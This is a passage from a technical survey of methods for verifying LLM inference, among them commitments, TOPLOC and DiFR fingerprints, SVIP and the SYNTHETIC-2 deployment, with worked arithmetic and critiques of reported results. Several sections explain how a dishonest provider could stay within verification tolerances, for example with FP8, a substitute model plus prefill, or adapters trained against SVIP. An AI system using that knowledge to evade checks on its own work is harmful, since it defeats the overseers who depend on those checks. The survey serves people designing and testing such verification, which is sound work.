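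They report that checking an opening took 12 milliseconds, compared with 17 seconds for a hash tree of about 17 million values with 64 branches at every node. The 17-second figure is hard to explain, since an opening from that tree contains only about 250 hashes, which a processor can compute in well under a millisecond. Ordinary hash trees have two branches at every node and even shorter openings.

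The commitment doesn't show that the activations came from the right model, so the verifier picks entries and recomputes each one from the committed inputs and the public weights, allowing a small tolerance. Since it can't check every layer, it prioritizes those where errors change the output most, which it estimates from the weights. A provider can work out the same ranking and cheat in the other layers, so Baser and colleagues add a random choice. The verifier checks the high-priority layers with probability γ and a random set of layers otherwise.

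If the verifier checks a falsified layer with probability p, and a fraction ρ of the entries in that layer are wrong, then k random entries catch the provider with probability at least

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

For example, if γ is one half and a random set includes each layer a quarter of the time, p is 12.5% for a layer outside the priority set. With 1% of entries wrong and 100 samples, the formula gives an 8% chance of detection. The researchers measured a much higher detection rate of 96%, but this is an average over attacks they chose, such as adding noise to layers or altering the prompt. It doesn't apply to a provider who adapts to the verifier's method.

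VeriLLM is for networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs. The provider hashes the activations at certain layers into a Merkle tree and signs the root. Randomly selected verifiers then run the prompt and answer through the model in one prefill and compare their activations with the provider's, within a tolerance based on measurements of real hardware.

A lazy verifier could approve everything, since most answers are honest. Each verifier therefore has to commit to its own activations before it sees anyone else's, and then reveal randomly selected values. A program on a blockchain compares these values and penalises verifiers whose numbers don't match. The network also sends inference and verification jobs in the same format, so a worker can't tell which it is doing.

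The verifiers vote, so one honest verifier is not enough. If 30% of all verifiers were dishonest, a random group of three would have a dishonest majority about 22% of the time. Wang and colleagues allow one appeal to a new group, and argue that the threat of an appeal makes honest voting the best strategy as long as most verifiers in the whole network are honest. Their argument assumes that verifiers respond to rewards and penalties.

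The claim that verification takes 1% as much compute as inference is doubtful for busy servers. Wang and colleagues calculate this figure by dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. The result is 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt, and it leaves out the verifier's work on the answer. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is only three to five times as fast as decode on a busy server. If so, verifying a long answer would take 20 to 33% as much compute as generating it, and each additional verifier would add the same amount. A rerun could take less than 1% if the provider served one conversation at a time.

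### What lies between the opened parts

An opening shows that a record has not changed since the provider committed to it, but the record may have been false from the start. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that committed records can contain invalid computation anywhere outside the part the verifier checks. How much this matters depends on what the provider falsifies.

Suppose an audit opens one random token of a 1,000-token answer and ten random layers of the model's 80, and the checks never miss an error in the opened parts. The table shows how many audits it takes to catch the provider with 99% confidence.

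| What the provider falsifies | Chance that one audit finds it | Audits needed if every request is false | Audits needed if 1% of requests are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, every token | 100% | 1 | 459 |
| One layer, every token | 12.5% | 35 | 3,682 |
| All layers, one token | 0.1% | 4,603 | 460,515 |
| One layer, one token | 0.0125% | 36,840 | 3.7 million |

A provider who uses a smaller or more coarsely rounded model to save money falsifies nearly all of its records, as in the first row. Someone who wants to change what an answer says may need to falsify only one token. The model continues from that token as if it had generated it, so all the later records are correct.

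How the verifier selects the layers also affects these odds. If it opens ten consecutive layers out of 80, there are 71 possible ranges, and only one of them includes the first layer. A provider who falsifies that layer has a 1.4% chance of being caught in each audit, instead of 12.5%, unless the ranges can wrap around from the last layer to the first.

A verifier that can do a limited amount of checking has to divide it between checking more requests and checking more of each request. Opening one token in many requests works best against a provider who replaces the whole model, but finding a single false token requires opening most of an answer. If the verifier opens the same positions in several requests at once to save work, the results are no longer independent, and the formula for n checks has to be adjusted.

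An audit can confirm that a token's attention is correct for the committed keys and values of earlier tokens without confirming that those keys and values came from the prompt. CommitLLM's routine audit checks where they came from for a sample of the earlier tokens. If the provider falsified the keys and values of one token out of 4,096, perhaps to hide a word of the prompt, an audit that sampled 20 tokens would have about a 1 in 200 chance of catching the change. A deep audit opens the keys and values of every earlier token and all the requested layers, so the provider has to send more data.

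## Making and checking a fingerprint of the activations

A provider that commits to its records with a hash tree has to store them all. If the verifier is willing to rerun the model, the provider can avoid that storage by sending an activation fingerprint with each answer. The fingerprint has to tolerate rounding differences between the two runs, which an ordinary hash does not.

### Why an ordinary hash rejects honest machines

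For 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, the final hidden states contain 131,072 numbers. Suppose each number from an honest provider has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of differing from the verifier's, and only in its last bit. The chance that all the numbers match is 0.999 to the power 131,072, or about 10⁻⁵⁷, so the two SHA-256 hashes would almost certainly differ. The verifier also couldn't tell from the hashes whether one bit differed or the provider had run another model.

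Rounding the numbers more coarsely before hashing them helps, but not enough. If both sides round to the nearest ten, 14.9 becomes 10 and 15.1 becomes 20, though they are almost equal. If noise has a 1% chance of pushing each of 128 numbers across such a boundary, all the rounded numbers agree only 28% of the time.

A locality-sensitive hash gives two inputs the same result with high probability if they are close together and with low probability if they are far apart. For example, both sides can multiply their activations by the same random vector and keep only the sign of the result. Two activation vectors whose directions are one degree apart then get the same sign 99.4% of the time, and two at right angles get it half the time. With many random vectors, the number of differing signs gives an estimate of the angle between the activations, and the verifier can set a tolerance on that number.

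Because of this tolerance, it is easy to find different activations with the same locality-sensitive hash, unlike with an ordinary hash. An activation fingerprint therefore determines only the features it summarises.

### Why large activations survive rounding

TOPLOC (Ong et al., ICML 2025) summarises the largest activations. The provider takes the final hidden states of 32 tokens and records the position and size of the 128 largest numbers, about 0.1% of the total for Llama 3.1 8B.

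Large numbers are a good choice because small shifts usually leave their stored values unchanged. Suppose that adding in a different order shifts every activation by about 0.02. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/8 apart, so the shift changes the stored value of an activation near 30 about one time in six, and then by a single step. Near 0.1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are only 0.0005 apart, so the same shift moves an activation by about 40 steps.

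Large activations also tend to stay among the 128 largest, since most of them are well above the cut-off. Noise can still swap the 128th largest number with the 129th, and a few such swaps are normal between honest machines. In the worst honest run that Ong and colleagues measured, 28 of the 128 numbers had the wrong exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its order of magnitude.

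### Packing positions and values into a polynomial

A position among 131,072 takes 17 bits and a bf16 value takes 16, so sending 128 pairs of position and value would take 528 bytes. TOPLOC halves this by finding a polynomial that gives the right value at each position and sending only its coefficients. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different positions, and it has 128 coefficients. TOPLOC does the arithmetic modulo a prime, as in an exact Freivalds check, so that the polynomial passes through every point without rounding.

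Here is a small example modulo 11. Suppose the three largest activations are at positions 1, 4 and 6, with values 9, 3 and 5. The provider looks for a polynomial a + bx + cx² that satisfies

a + b + c = 9,

a + 4b + 5c = 3,

a + 6b + 3c = 5.

The coefficients 5 and 3 of c are the remainders of 4² = 16 and 6² = 36. Subtracting the first equation from the other two leaves 3b + 4c = 5 and 5b + 2c = 7, whose solution is b = 6 and c = 5. The first equation then gives a = 9, so the polynomial is

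9 + 6x + 5x².

The polynomial 9 + 6x + 5x² gives 20 at x = 1, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. At x = 4 it gives 113, which leaves 3, and at x = 6 it gives 225, which leaves 5. The provider sends the three coefficients 9, 6 and 5 instead of six numbers.

Suppose the verifier's rerun gives 6 instead of 5 at position 6, a difference that could easily be rounding. The verifier evaluates the provider's polynomial at the positions of its own three largest activations, which gives 9, 3 and 5, and compares these with its own 9, 3 and 6. It can't compare coefficients because its own polynomial is now 5 + 4x², which differs from the provider's in all three.

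Suppose the provider ran a different model, and the verifier's largest activations are at positions 2, 3 and 8. The provider's polynomial gives 8, 6 and 3 at those positions. These values are unrelated to any activation, because the provider fitted the polynomial only to positions 1, 4 and 6.

In the real version, positions can be as high as 131,071, which is too large for two bytes. The program therefore divides each position by a number, chosen so that all 128 remainders are different, and keeps the remainder. That number takes 2 bytes and the coefficients take 256, for a total of 258. In the example included with Ong and colleagues' library, the number is always 65,497, a prime. It is also large enough for the values, since the 16 bits of any finite bf16 number, read as a whole number, give at most 65,407.

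The library makes one fingerprint for the whole prompt and one for each block of the answer. In its example, a 5-token prompt and a 10-token answer divided into blocks of 3 tokens produce five fingerprints. The usual block is 32 tokens.

### Comparing exponents and mantissas

The verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and the answer in one prefill and finds its own 128 largest activations in each block. It then evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions, reads each result as a bf16 number, and compares it in two parts with its own activation.

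The exponent gives the largest power of two at or below the number, and the mantissa gives the number's position between that power and the next, in 128 steps. For example, 316 is 256 plus 30 steps of 2, so its exponent is 8 and its mantissa is 30. If the verifier has 318 instead, the exponents agree and the mantissas differ by 1. If the polynomial gives a meaningless number, the exponents agree by chance about once in 256 times. With 128 meaningless numbers, the verifier should expect at most one exponent to match.

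Two honest machines occasionally compute nearly equal numbers that have different exponents. For example, 510 and 512 are neighbours in bf16, but 510 has exponent 8 and 512 has exponent 9. The tolerance has to allow for such cases as well as for swaps near the cut-off.

TOPLOC allows up to 38 exponent mismatches among the 128 numbers. Where the exponents agree, the mantissas may differ by up to 10 steps on average and up to 8 at the median. In the library's example, the verifier's activations are all 1% larger than the provider's. Every exponent still matches, and the average mantissa difference in each fingerprint is between 1 and 2 steps.

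### The tests and what zero errors can show

Ong and colleagues tested three model families, running 400 prompts for each GPU configuration. They varied the GPU setup and the implementation of attention, so the provider and the verifier often added up the same numbers in different orders. They also simulated dishonest providers that altered the prompt or used a different model, while the verifier reran the claimed prompt and model.

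Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 exponents, and altered prompts had at least 67. With a threshold of 38, every honest run passed and every dishonest one failed, which is the basis for the claim that TOPLOC detects changes to the model, prompt or precision "with 100% accuracy". The closest altered prompt still matched the rerun on 61 exponents, probably because a hidden instruction leaves the text of the answer in place, so the rerun processes most of the same tokens and produces similar activations.

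Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the same error tables they used to report the result. Any limit on exponent mismatches from 28 to 66 would have separated these runs perfectly. Their result shows that the honest and dishonest runs they collected don't overlap, but not how well the thresholds would work on new runs. A fairer test would be to set the thresholds on half of the data and count errors on the other half, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they trained their own detectors.

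The sample size also limits what zero errors can show, as it did for Veit's 500 clean runs. If 400 independent runs produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or one in 133. Ten configurations with 400 runs each would lower the limit to 0.075%, but only if the runs were independent, which they aren't if they repeat the same prompts on different GPUs.

The same calculation applies to missed cheats, but only to cheats like the ones in the tests.

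### Cheats that stay within the tolerances

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC is weak at detecting 8-bit precision (FP8), probably because its tolerances are wide. A median difference of 8 mantissa steps corresponds to a change of 3 to 6% in a typical large activation. Rounding weights to 8 bits changes the result of one matrix product by about 0.9%, by the rough estimate in the earlier bf16 example. Errors from many layers add up but partly cancel, so the final activations can easily stay within tolerance. The small errors also explain why FP8 hardly affects the quality of the answers.

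Karvonen and colleagues also conclude that a single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. The problem is mostly the thresholds, since the fingerprint contains enough information to detect these changes. A simple classifier trained on the same features detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a handful of tokens. (Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, needed less data for the same accuracy.) But they trained each classifier on examples of honest runs and of one misconfiguration, so a verifier would need to know which cheats to expect.

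Baser and colleagues tested TOPLOC against a different set of attacks. It detected 82.6% of them, compared with 96.0% for their own method. TOPLOC did almost perfectly on the attacks from its original tests, worse when the provider added noise to the model, and worst when the provider made small changes to the prompt, such as swapping a name or an adjective. On those prompts, their own method's detection rate was up to 48% higher.

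Baser and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, and one result in their comparison is hard to explain. They list a 0% detection rate for a verifier that compares the complete final hidden state, even though they describe this verifier as an upper bound on accuracy. A TOPLOC fingerprint summarizes that same hidden state, so it should not detect more than a full comparison does.

They attribute TOPLOC's misses to attacks that preserve the final activations. The logits are computed from the final hidden state alone, so an attack that left all of it unchanged could not change the answer. To get past TOPLOC and change which token the server picks, an attack has to keep most of the 128 largest numbers about the same while changing enough of the other 130,944. Small changes to a prompt may do this when two tokens have nearly equal logits.

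### What a fingerprint costs

A fingerprint adds about 8 bytes per token, regardless of the model's size. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the provider sends 32 fingerprints, or 8.3 KB. The full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for the same answer would take 8.2 MB. Maverick sends more than that for a single token.

Ong and colleagues report that the provider needs 0.26 milliseconds per token to make the fingerprints. This is small compared with the tens of milliseconds a server typically takes to generate one token of a single conversation, but it could matter more on a busy server. Solberg's 8-bit server returned 366 tokens a second across 32 conversations, or one every 2.7 milliseconds. Stopping to compute fingerprints would slow such a server by about a tenth, although a separate processor could do much of the work in parallel.

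The verifier needs 81 milliseconds, almost all of it for the rerun. Baser and colleagues also list 81 milliseconds for Llama 2 13B when the verifier compares complete hidden states, so decoding and comparing the fingerprints adds almost no time.

Llama 2 13B takes 26 GB of the verifier's GPU memory at two bytes per weight. Baser and colleagues list 71 GB for TOPLOC's verifier but 25 GB for the verifier that compares complete hidden states. Both rerun the same model, so the larger figure probably reflects the test setup.

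### SVIP and its trained detector

An earlier method, *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), avoids the rerun by training a small neural network to recognise the hidden states of one particular model. It is designed for a marketplace where people rent computing power from strangers. Customers there would struggle to identify the model from its text alone. A classifier trained on 90,000 prompts to tell the answers of Llama 2 13B from those of six smaller models wrongly rejected 36% of the Llama answers and accepted 59% of the others.

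SVIP has three parties, because the marketplace has to train the detector:

1. The marketplace trains two networks together on hidden states from the claimed model. One compresses the final hidden states of a prompt into 1,024 numbers, and the other uses those numbers to predict a label for the prompt.
2. The provider runs the claimed model on the customer's prompt, compresses the hidden states with the first network, and returns the 1,024 numbers with the answer.
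3. The customer computes the correct label from the prompt, runs the second network on the provider's numbers, and accepts if the predicted label is close enough to the correct one.

The networks are trained only on hidden states from the claimed model, so they usually predict wrongly when given hidden states from another model.

In a simple version of the scheme, the rule for computing the label is public, so a provider can cheat without running any language model. It computes the label and searches for 1,024 numbers that make the second network predict it. This worked 99.9% of the time. In the full version, the label also depends on a secret 48-bit string that only the customer and the marketplace have. The provider receives an encoded form of the secret, which it needs for the compression, but it can't easily recover the secret from it.

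Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations and 30 secrets for each prompt. They set the tolerance so that about 5% of honest answers would fail. In the tests, the check wrongly flagged 3.0 to 4.4% of honest prompts, depending on the model. It missed at most 2.4% of cases where the provider substituted one of six smaller models. If both error rates are below 5% and errors on different prompts are independent, the customer can bring both below one in 100,000 by combining the results of 30 prompts.

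The table compares SVIP with TOPLOC, based on the developers' own figures. The times are for Llama 2 13B.

| | SVIP | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| What the fingerprint covers | The prompt | The prompt and the answer |
| Data sent | About 4 KB per prompt | 258 bytes per 32 tokens |
| Provider's extra time | 1.7 ms per prompt | 0.26 ms per token |
| Verifier's time | 5.6 ms per prompt | 81 ms |
| Verifier's GPU memory | 1.4 GB | Enough for the whole model |
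| Preparation for a new model | Training a detector | None, with the standard thresholds |
| False alarms in tests | 3.0–4.4% | None observed |
| Missed cheats in tests | Up to 2.4% | None observed |

In their comparison, Ong and colleagues list SVIP's overhead per token, which makes it look much larger than it is. SVIP sends 4 KB once for each prompt, however long the answer is. TOPLOC reaches 4 KB after about 500 tokens.

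SVIP's main advantage is that the customer needs neither the model nor a large GPU. But the provider's 1,024 numbers depend only on the prompt, so a provider could run the claimed model on the prompt and generate the answer with a cheaper one. The tests are also easier than TOPLOC's in one respect, because the substitutes in the main tests had at most 7 billion parameters, and a quantised copy of the claimed model would probably be much harder to recognise.

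The detector also becomes less secure with use. A provider who collects enough prompts under one secret can train an adapter, a small network that makes a cheaper model's hidden states look like the claimed model's. For Llama 2 13B, this attack succeeded less than half the time with up to 400 prompts. The marketplace therefore replaces each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retrains the detector after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million prompts. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU. TOPLOC needs no secret because the verifier reruns the model to get the correct values.

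### SYNTHETIC-2 and models split across machines

Ong and colleagues work at Prime Intellect, which trains and runs models on computers contributed by people around the world, so it has to check the work of machines it doesn't control. The company first used TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2, a training run for a model with 32 billion parameters, to check all the outside machines that generated answers for the model to learn from.

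Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes a larger project that the company started in June 2025. Volunteers' computers ran open models on mathematics, programming and puzzle problems to produce worked solutions for training other models. Anyone could join without asking permission. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, has hundreds of billions of parameters and doesn't fit on one GPU, so the software split its layers among several machines. Each machine ran a few layers and passed its activations to the next. The last machine picked the token and sent it back to the first, which started on the next token.

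The company extended the method for this setting in TOPLOC v2. The last machine's fingerprint covers the whole group, because the final hidden state depends on the work of every stage. If it passes, the verifier accepts the work of all the machines. If it fails, the verifier reruns the model one stage at a time and compares each stage's result with that machine's fingerprint. Suppose a group consists of machines A, B and C, and B used coarser weights. A's fingerprint matches the rerun and B's doesn't, so the verifier rejects the answer and withholds B's reward. C's results are wrong only because C received wrong activations from B, so the verifier blames only the first machine whose fingerprint fails.

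Accepting a whole group of machines based on one fingerprint saves work, but a machine can still cheat if its errors stay within the tolerance of the final check. The noise from honest machines may also be larger than in a single-machine run, because several types of GPU can work on one answer.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that the run produced 4 million solutions on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from home graphics cards to data-centre machines with eight H200s. The system penalised machines 37 times. The company gives this as a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, or about one in 108,000 solutions, so it appears to regard all 37 as honest work. The rate is about 800 times lower than the limit that 400 clean runs can establish, and it was measured on a wide mix of hardware after the thresholds had been set. It is therefore much better evidence of few false alarms than the original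 tests, although the rate per check would be higher if the verifier checked only some of the solutions.

The run provides no comparable evidence about missed cheats. Prime Intellect does not report how many real cheats it caught, and nobody knows how many machines cheated unnoticed. It also does not report planting dishonest machines among the volunteers, which would have been one way to measure how often the check misses cheats.

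In SYNTHETIC-2, checking a solution took a median of 25 times less computing time than generating it again, averaged across the models. TOPLOC's library is advertised as saving up to 100 times. Both figures are far above prefill's usual three- to fivefold advantage on a busy server. Slow generation probably explains most of the difference in SYNTHETIC-2, because some groups sent activations over the internet for every token.

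TOPLOC v2 also adds a check on how the machines pick tokens. The original fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by other means, run the claimed model over it in one prefill, and send a fingerprint that passes. In TOPLOC v2, the machines draw their random numbers in a reproducible way, so the verifier can estimate which tokens the claimed model would have picked. The company promised a paper on this method in June 2025 and still described it as forthcoming when it released the results in July.

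## Comparing projected activations and sampled tokens with a trusted rerun

TOPLOC's fingerprint covers only the 128 largest of the 131,072 activations that Llama 3.1 8B produces for 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR condenses all of them into a few numbers. Token-DiFR needs only the text the provider returned, without a fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues published both DiFR ("divergence from reference") checks in November 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted their paper for 2026. In both checks, as in TOPLOC, the verifier runs the claimed model over the prompt and answer in one prefill.

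### Why distances survive a random projection

The provider and the verifier generate the same matrix P from a shared seed. P has D columns, one for each activation in a token's hidden state, and k rows, where k is much smaller than D. The rows are random unit vectors at right angles to each other. For each token, the provider multiplies its activations a by P and sends the k results as a fingerprint, f = Pa. The verifier computes Pâ from its own activations â and measures the distance between the two fingerprints.

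Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so

f − f̂ = P(a − â).

The verifier therefore obtains the projection of the difference between the two sets of activations without receiving a. A random direction captures on average 1/D of a vector's squared length, because the squared lengths along D perpendicular directions add up to the total and each has the same average. The k rows together capture k/D on average, so the projection multiplies the distance by about √(k/D).

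Suppose each token has four activations and P has the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The provider's activations are (4, 2, 7, 1) and the verifier's are (4, 3, 7, 1), so the distance between them is 1. Their fingerprints are (7, 4) and (7.5, 3.5), which are √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 apart. If the verifier's activations were instead (5, 2, 6, 1), they would be 1.41 away from the provider's, but both fingerprints would be (7, 4).

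More rows make this less likely. When k is much smaller than D, the captured share of the squared length typically varies by about √(2/k) of its average, or 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. In a common form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, about 8 ln N / ε² rows are enough to preserve all the distances among N vectors to within a fraction ε, whatever the value of D. Their fingerprints have only 2 to 64 numbers per token, too few for the lemma to guarantee much. For a thousand vectors and a 10% margin, the formula gives about 5,500 numbers per token, more than the 4,096 activations in Llama 3.1 8B. Each distance is therefore a rough estimate, and the evidence that rough estimates are enough comes from experiments.

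As with TOPLOC, a provider can write the answer with a model that needs less compute, then get a valid fingerprint from a single prefill of the claimed model. The prefill takes a third to a fifth of the compute of decoding, so if the substitute model needs a tenth of the claimed model's compute, the provider still saves more than half. Karvonen and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the provider gains nothing from the substitution because it would have to run the claimed model as well.

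### Scoring the claimed token

Token-DiFR closes this gap by checking which token the server picked. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which vLLM and most other serving software use to sample tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the server draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It multiplies this noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once the sampling seed fixes the noise, only rounding in the logits can change the choice.

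Suppose the text so far is "Would you like some", the temperature is 1, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Score | Shortfall if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| coffee | 1.9 | 0.15 | 2.05 | 0.05 |
| soup | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.80 |

The verifier would have picked "tea". If the provider claims "coffee", rounding is a good explanation, since the gap between two logits need only shift by slightly more than 0.05. "Soup" would require a shift of 1.80. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 10,000 fell short of the verifier's pick by that much, probably because a small shift had moved a token with a lot of noise across the sampling rule's cut-off.

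A verifier without the seed could conclude very little from this one token, because the three possible answers have probabilities of 49%, 44% and 7%, and none of them would be surprising.

In general, for logits ℓ, noise g and temperature T, the shortfall of a claimed token c is

max_i (ℓ_i + T g_i) − (ℓ_c + T g_c).

Shortfalls at different temperatures are comparable because the temperature multiplies the noise, not the logits. If the verifier's sampling rule excludes the claimed token, the shortfall is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. It then averages the shortfalls over many tokens. If an honest provider's token differs from the verifier's early in an answer, later comparisons are still valid, because the verifier computes each position's logits from the text the provider returned.

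The customer should choose the seed, because a provider who chose it could regenerate the answer with different seeds until it got the wording it wanted, and every version would pass. The provider must also disclose how its software turns a seed into noise (vLLM's method is public). If the provider logs the seeds, a verifier can check any past request, as Karvonen and colleagues point out in the conference abstract.

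Other samplers need a different score. HuggingFace's library, for example, lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains a random number u. Here "tea" would occupy 0 to 0.49, "coffee" 0.49 to 0.93, and "soup" the rest. If u is 0.48, the server picks "tea", but "coffee" starts only 0.01 away, so an honest machine might have picked "coffee" instead. The verifier centres a narrow bell curve on u and scores the claimed token by the area under the curve within that token's interval.

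Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server, is harder to check. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline, but have not tested, a check in which the server records how it arrived at each token and the verifier runs both models.

### How many tokens a verifier needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested both checks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran each model in nine configurations on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They report about a million tokens per configuration, although the counts in their appendix range from 380,000 to 810,000.

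Five of the nine configurations were honest. The reference ran vLLM in bf16 on one H200 GPU, at temperature 1 and with a fixed seed. The other four honest configurations changed only the hardware or software, using one A100 GPU, four H200s sharing the computation, four A100s sharing the computation, or HuggingFace's library in place of vLLM. The four dishonest configurations used 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, and the wrong seed, respectively.

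With the two 8B models, every honest configuration agreed with the verifier on about 99% of tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) reports similar disagreement from batch size alone, which changed 0.32% to 1.27% of tokens across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems. Dishonest runs also agreed on most tokens, with rates of 92–93% for 4-bit weights, 96–97% for an FP8 cache, and 76–85% for the wrong seed. Agreement is high even with the wrong seed because one token is often so likely that the noise makes no difference.

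A single disagreement therefore doesn't show that a provider is dishonest. An honest provider of Llama 3.1 8B disagrees with the verifier on about 3 of 300 tokens, compared with about 24 for a provider using 4-bit weights. The size of each shortfall is also evidence.

The table shows Token-DiFR's scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores are a version of the AUC that includes only tolerances at which at most 1% of honest batches fail. Guessing still scores 0.5.

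| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

For the two 8B models, Karvonen and colleagues found that an FP8 cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

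Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens because activations differ slightly at every token, even when both sides pick the same one. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its strict AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. For the FP8 cache, it was 0.998 with 16 tokens.

The paper's main results use the ordinary AUC, which exceeds 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens for Token-DiFR and 2 for Activation-DiFR. The strict AUC matters more to a verifier that must keep false alarms rare, and it reaches that level at 1,000 and 4 tokens respectively in these tests. The wrong seed can't affect the activations for a given text, yet Activation-DiFR scored an ordinary AUC of 0.85 on it from a single token. Its strict AUC was 0.51, close to guessing. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high ordinary AUC in such cases to small, consistent differences between hardware set-ups, which the classifiers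 learn to recognise.

They also built each batch from randomly chosen tokens, so a batch of 300 could come from nearly 300 different answers. The tokens of a single 300-token answer share a prompt and a server load, and may give less independent evidence. Token-DiFR needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect small deviations. At that size, it tests a provider's work as a whole and can't show which answers were wrong.

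### What counts as honest noise

Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance from pooled honest runs so that a provider would not fail just for using a different GPU from the verifier's. They counted a provider as suspicious only if its scores were worse than the pool's. They also capped extreme scores, and in some cases a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

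For the two 8B models, pooling made almost no difference. For the mixture of experts, the honest configurations differed a great deal:

| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match | Average shortfall | Shortfall exceeded by 1 token in 100 | Tokens the sampling rule excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: vLLM, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| vLLM, four H200s or four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
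| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.1% |
| HuggingFace, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.2% |
| *FP8 cache* | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.4% |
| *4-bit weights* | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.1% |
| *Temperature 1.1* | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.4% |

The rows in italics are dishonest. The averages leave out the tokens in the last column, whose shortfall is infinite.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded the HuggingFace run from the pool for this model because it deviated about as much as an FP8 cache, which they considered too much to call noise. Its average shortfall was even larger than that of the run with 4-bit weights, though it produced far fewer excluded tokens. They kept the run on one A100, which was about as far off as the FP8 cache. They acknowledge that the customer has to decide which of these differences to accept.

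The results depend heavily on which configurations count as honest. With only the reference configuration as the honest baseline, Token-DiFR caught all four deviations within a few thousand tokens. With the pool of vLLM runs as the baseline, it could no longer detect the higher temperature. With HuggingFace added, the FP8 cache became hard to detect too. It caught 4-bit weights and the wrong seed with all three baselines.

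The higher temperature is hard to see for a simple reason. Suppose the provider picks token c at temperature 1.1, while the verifier would have picked v at temperature 1. Then ℓ_c + 1.1g_c is at least ℓ_v + 1.1g_v, which rearranges to

(ℓ_v + g_v) − (ℓ_c + g_c) ≤ 0.1 × (g_c − g_v).

Two noise values rarely differ by more than a few units, so the shortfall on the left side rarely exceeds 0.5, which is well within the spread of the honest A100.

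Averages also hide rare errors. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the two most likely candidates, ignoring their logits. On the mixture-of-experts model, the average shortfall did not reveal the bug. When they kept only the scores beyond the 99.99th percentile of honest runs, they detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such detectors in parallel, although each one adds false alarms.

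The differences between honest machines are systematic, so checking more tokens doesn't remove them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies the serving software, the attention routine and the GPU from prompts and responses alone, tested on 4 inference engines, 6 attention mechanisms and 3 types of hardware. An honest provider whose set-up is missing from the pool may therefore fail more often as the verifier checks more tokens.

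Since a verifier can't collect runs from every possible set-up, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler calibration. The verifier degrades one reference configuration, for example with an FP8 cache, and accepts any provider that deviates no more than the degraded version does. In that example, it would also accept providers who really use an FP8 cache.

### Bytes per token

TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues, sends about 8 bytes per token and uses one set of tolerances for all models. To compare the two fingerprints fairly, Karvonen and colleagues let both methods send 1 to 64 numbers for some or all of every 32 tokens, and replaced fixed tolerances with a classifier trained on each method's own scores. The table therefore shows results for this refitted TOPLOC, and lists the fewest bytes per token each method needed to detect an FP8 cache with a given strict AUC.

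| Model and provider's GPU (verifier on H200) | Strict AUC | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| | 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| | 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| | 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

When the GPUs match, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC both need less than a byte per token, and Activation-DiFR needs about half as much as TOPLOC. With mismatched GPUs, Activation-DiFR needs 9 times as many bytes at the lower accuracy and 80 times as many at the higher one, so the choice of hardware affects the number of bytes much more than the choice of fingerprint.

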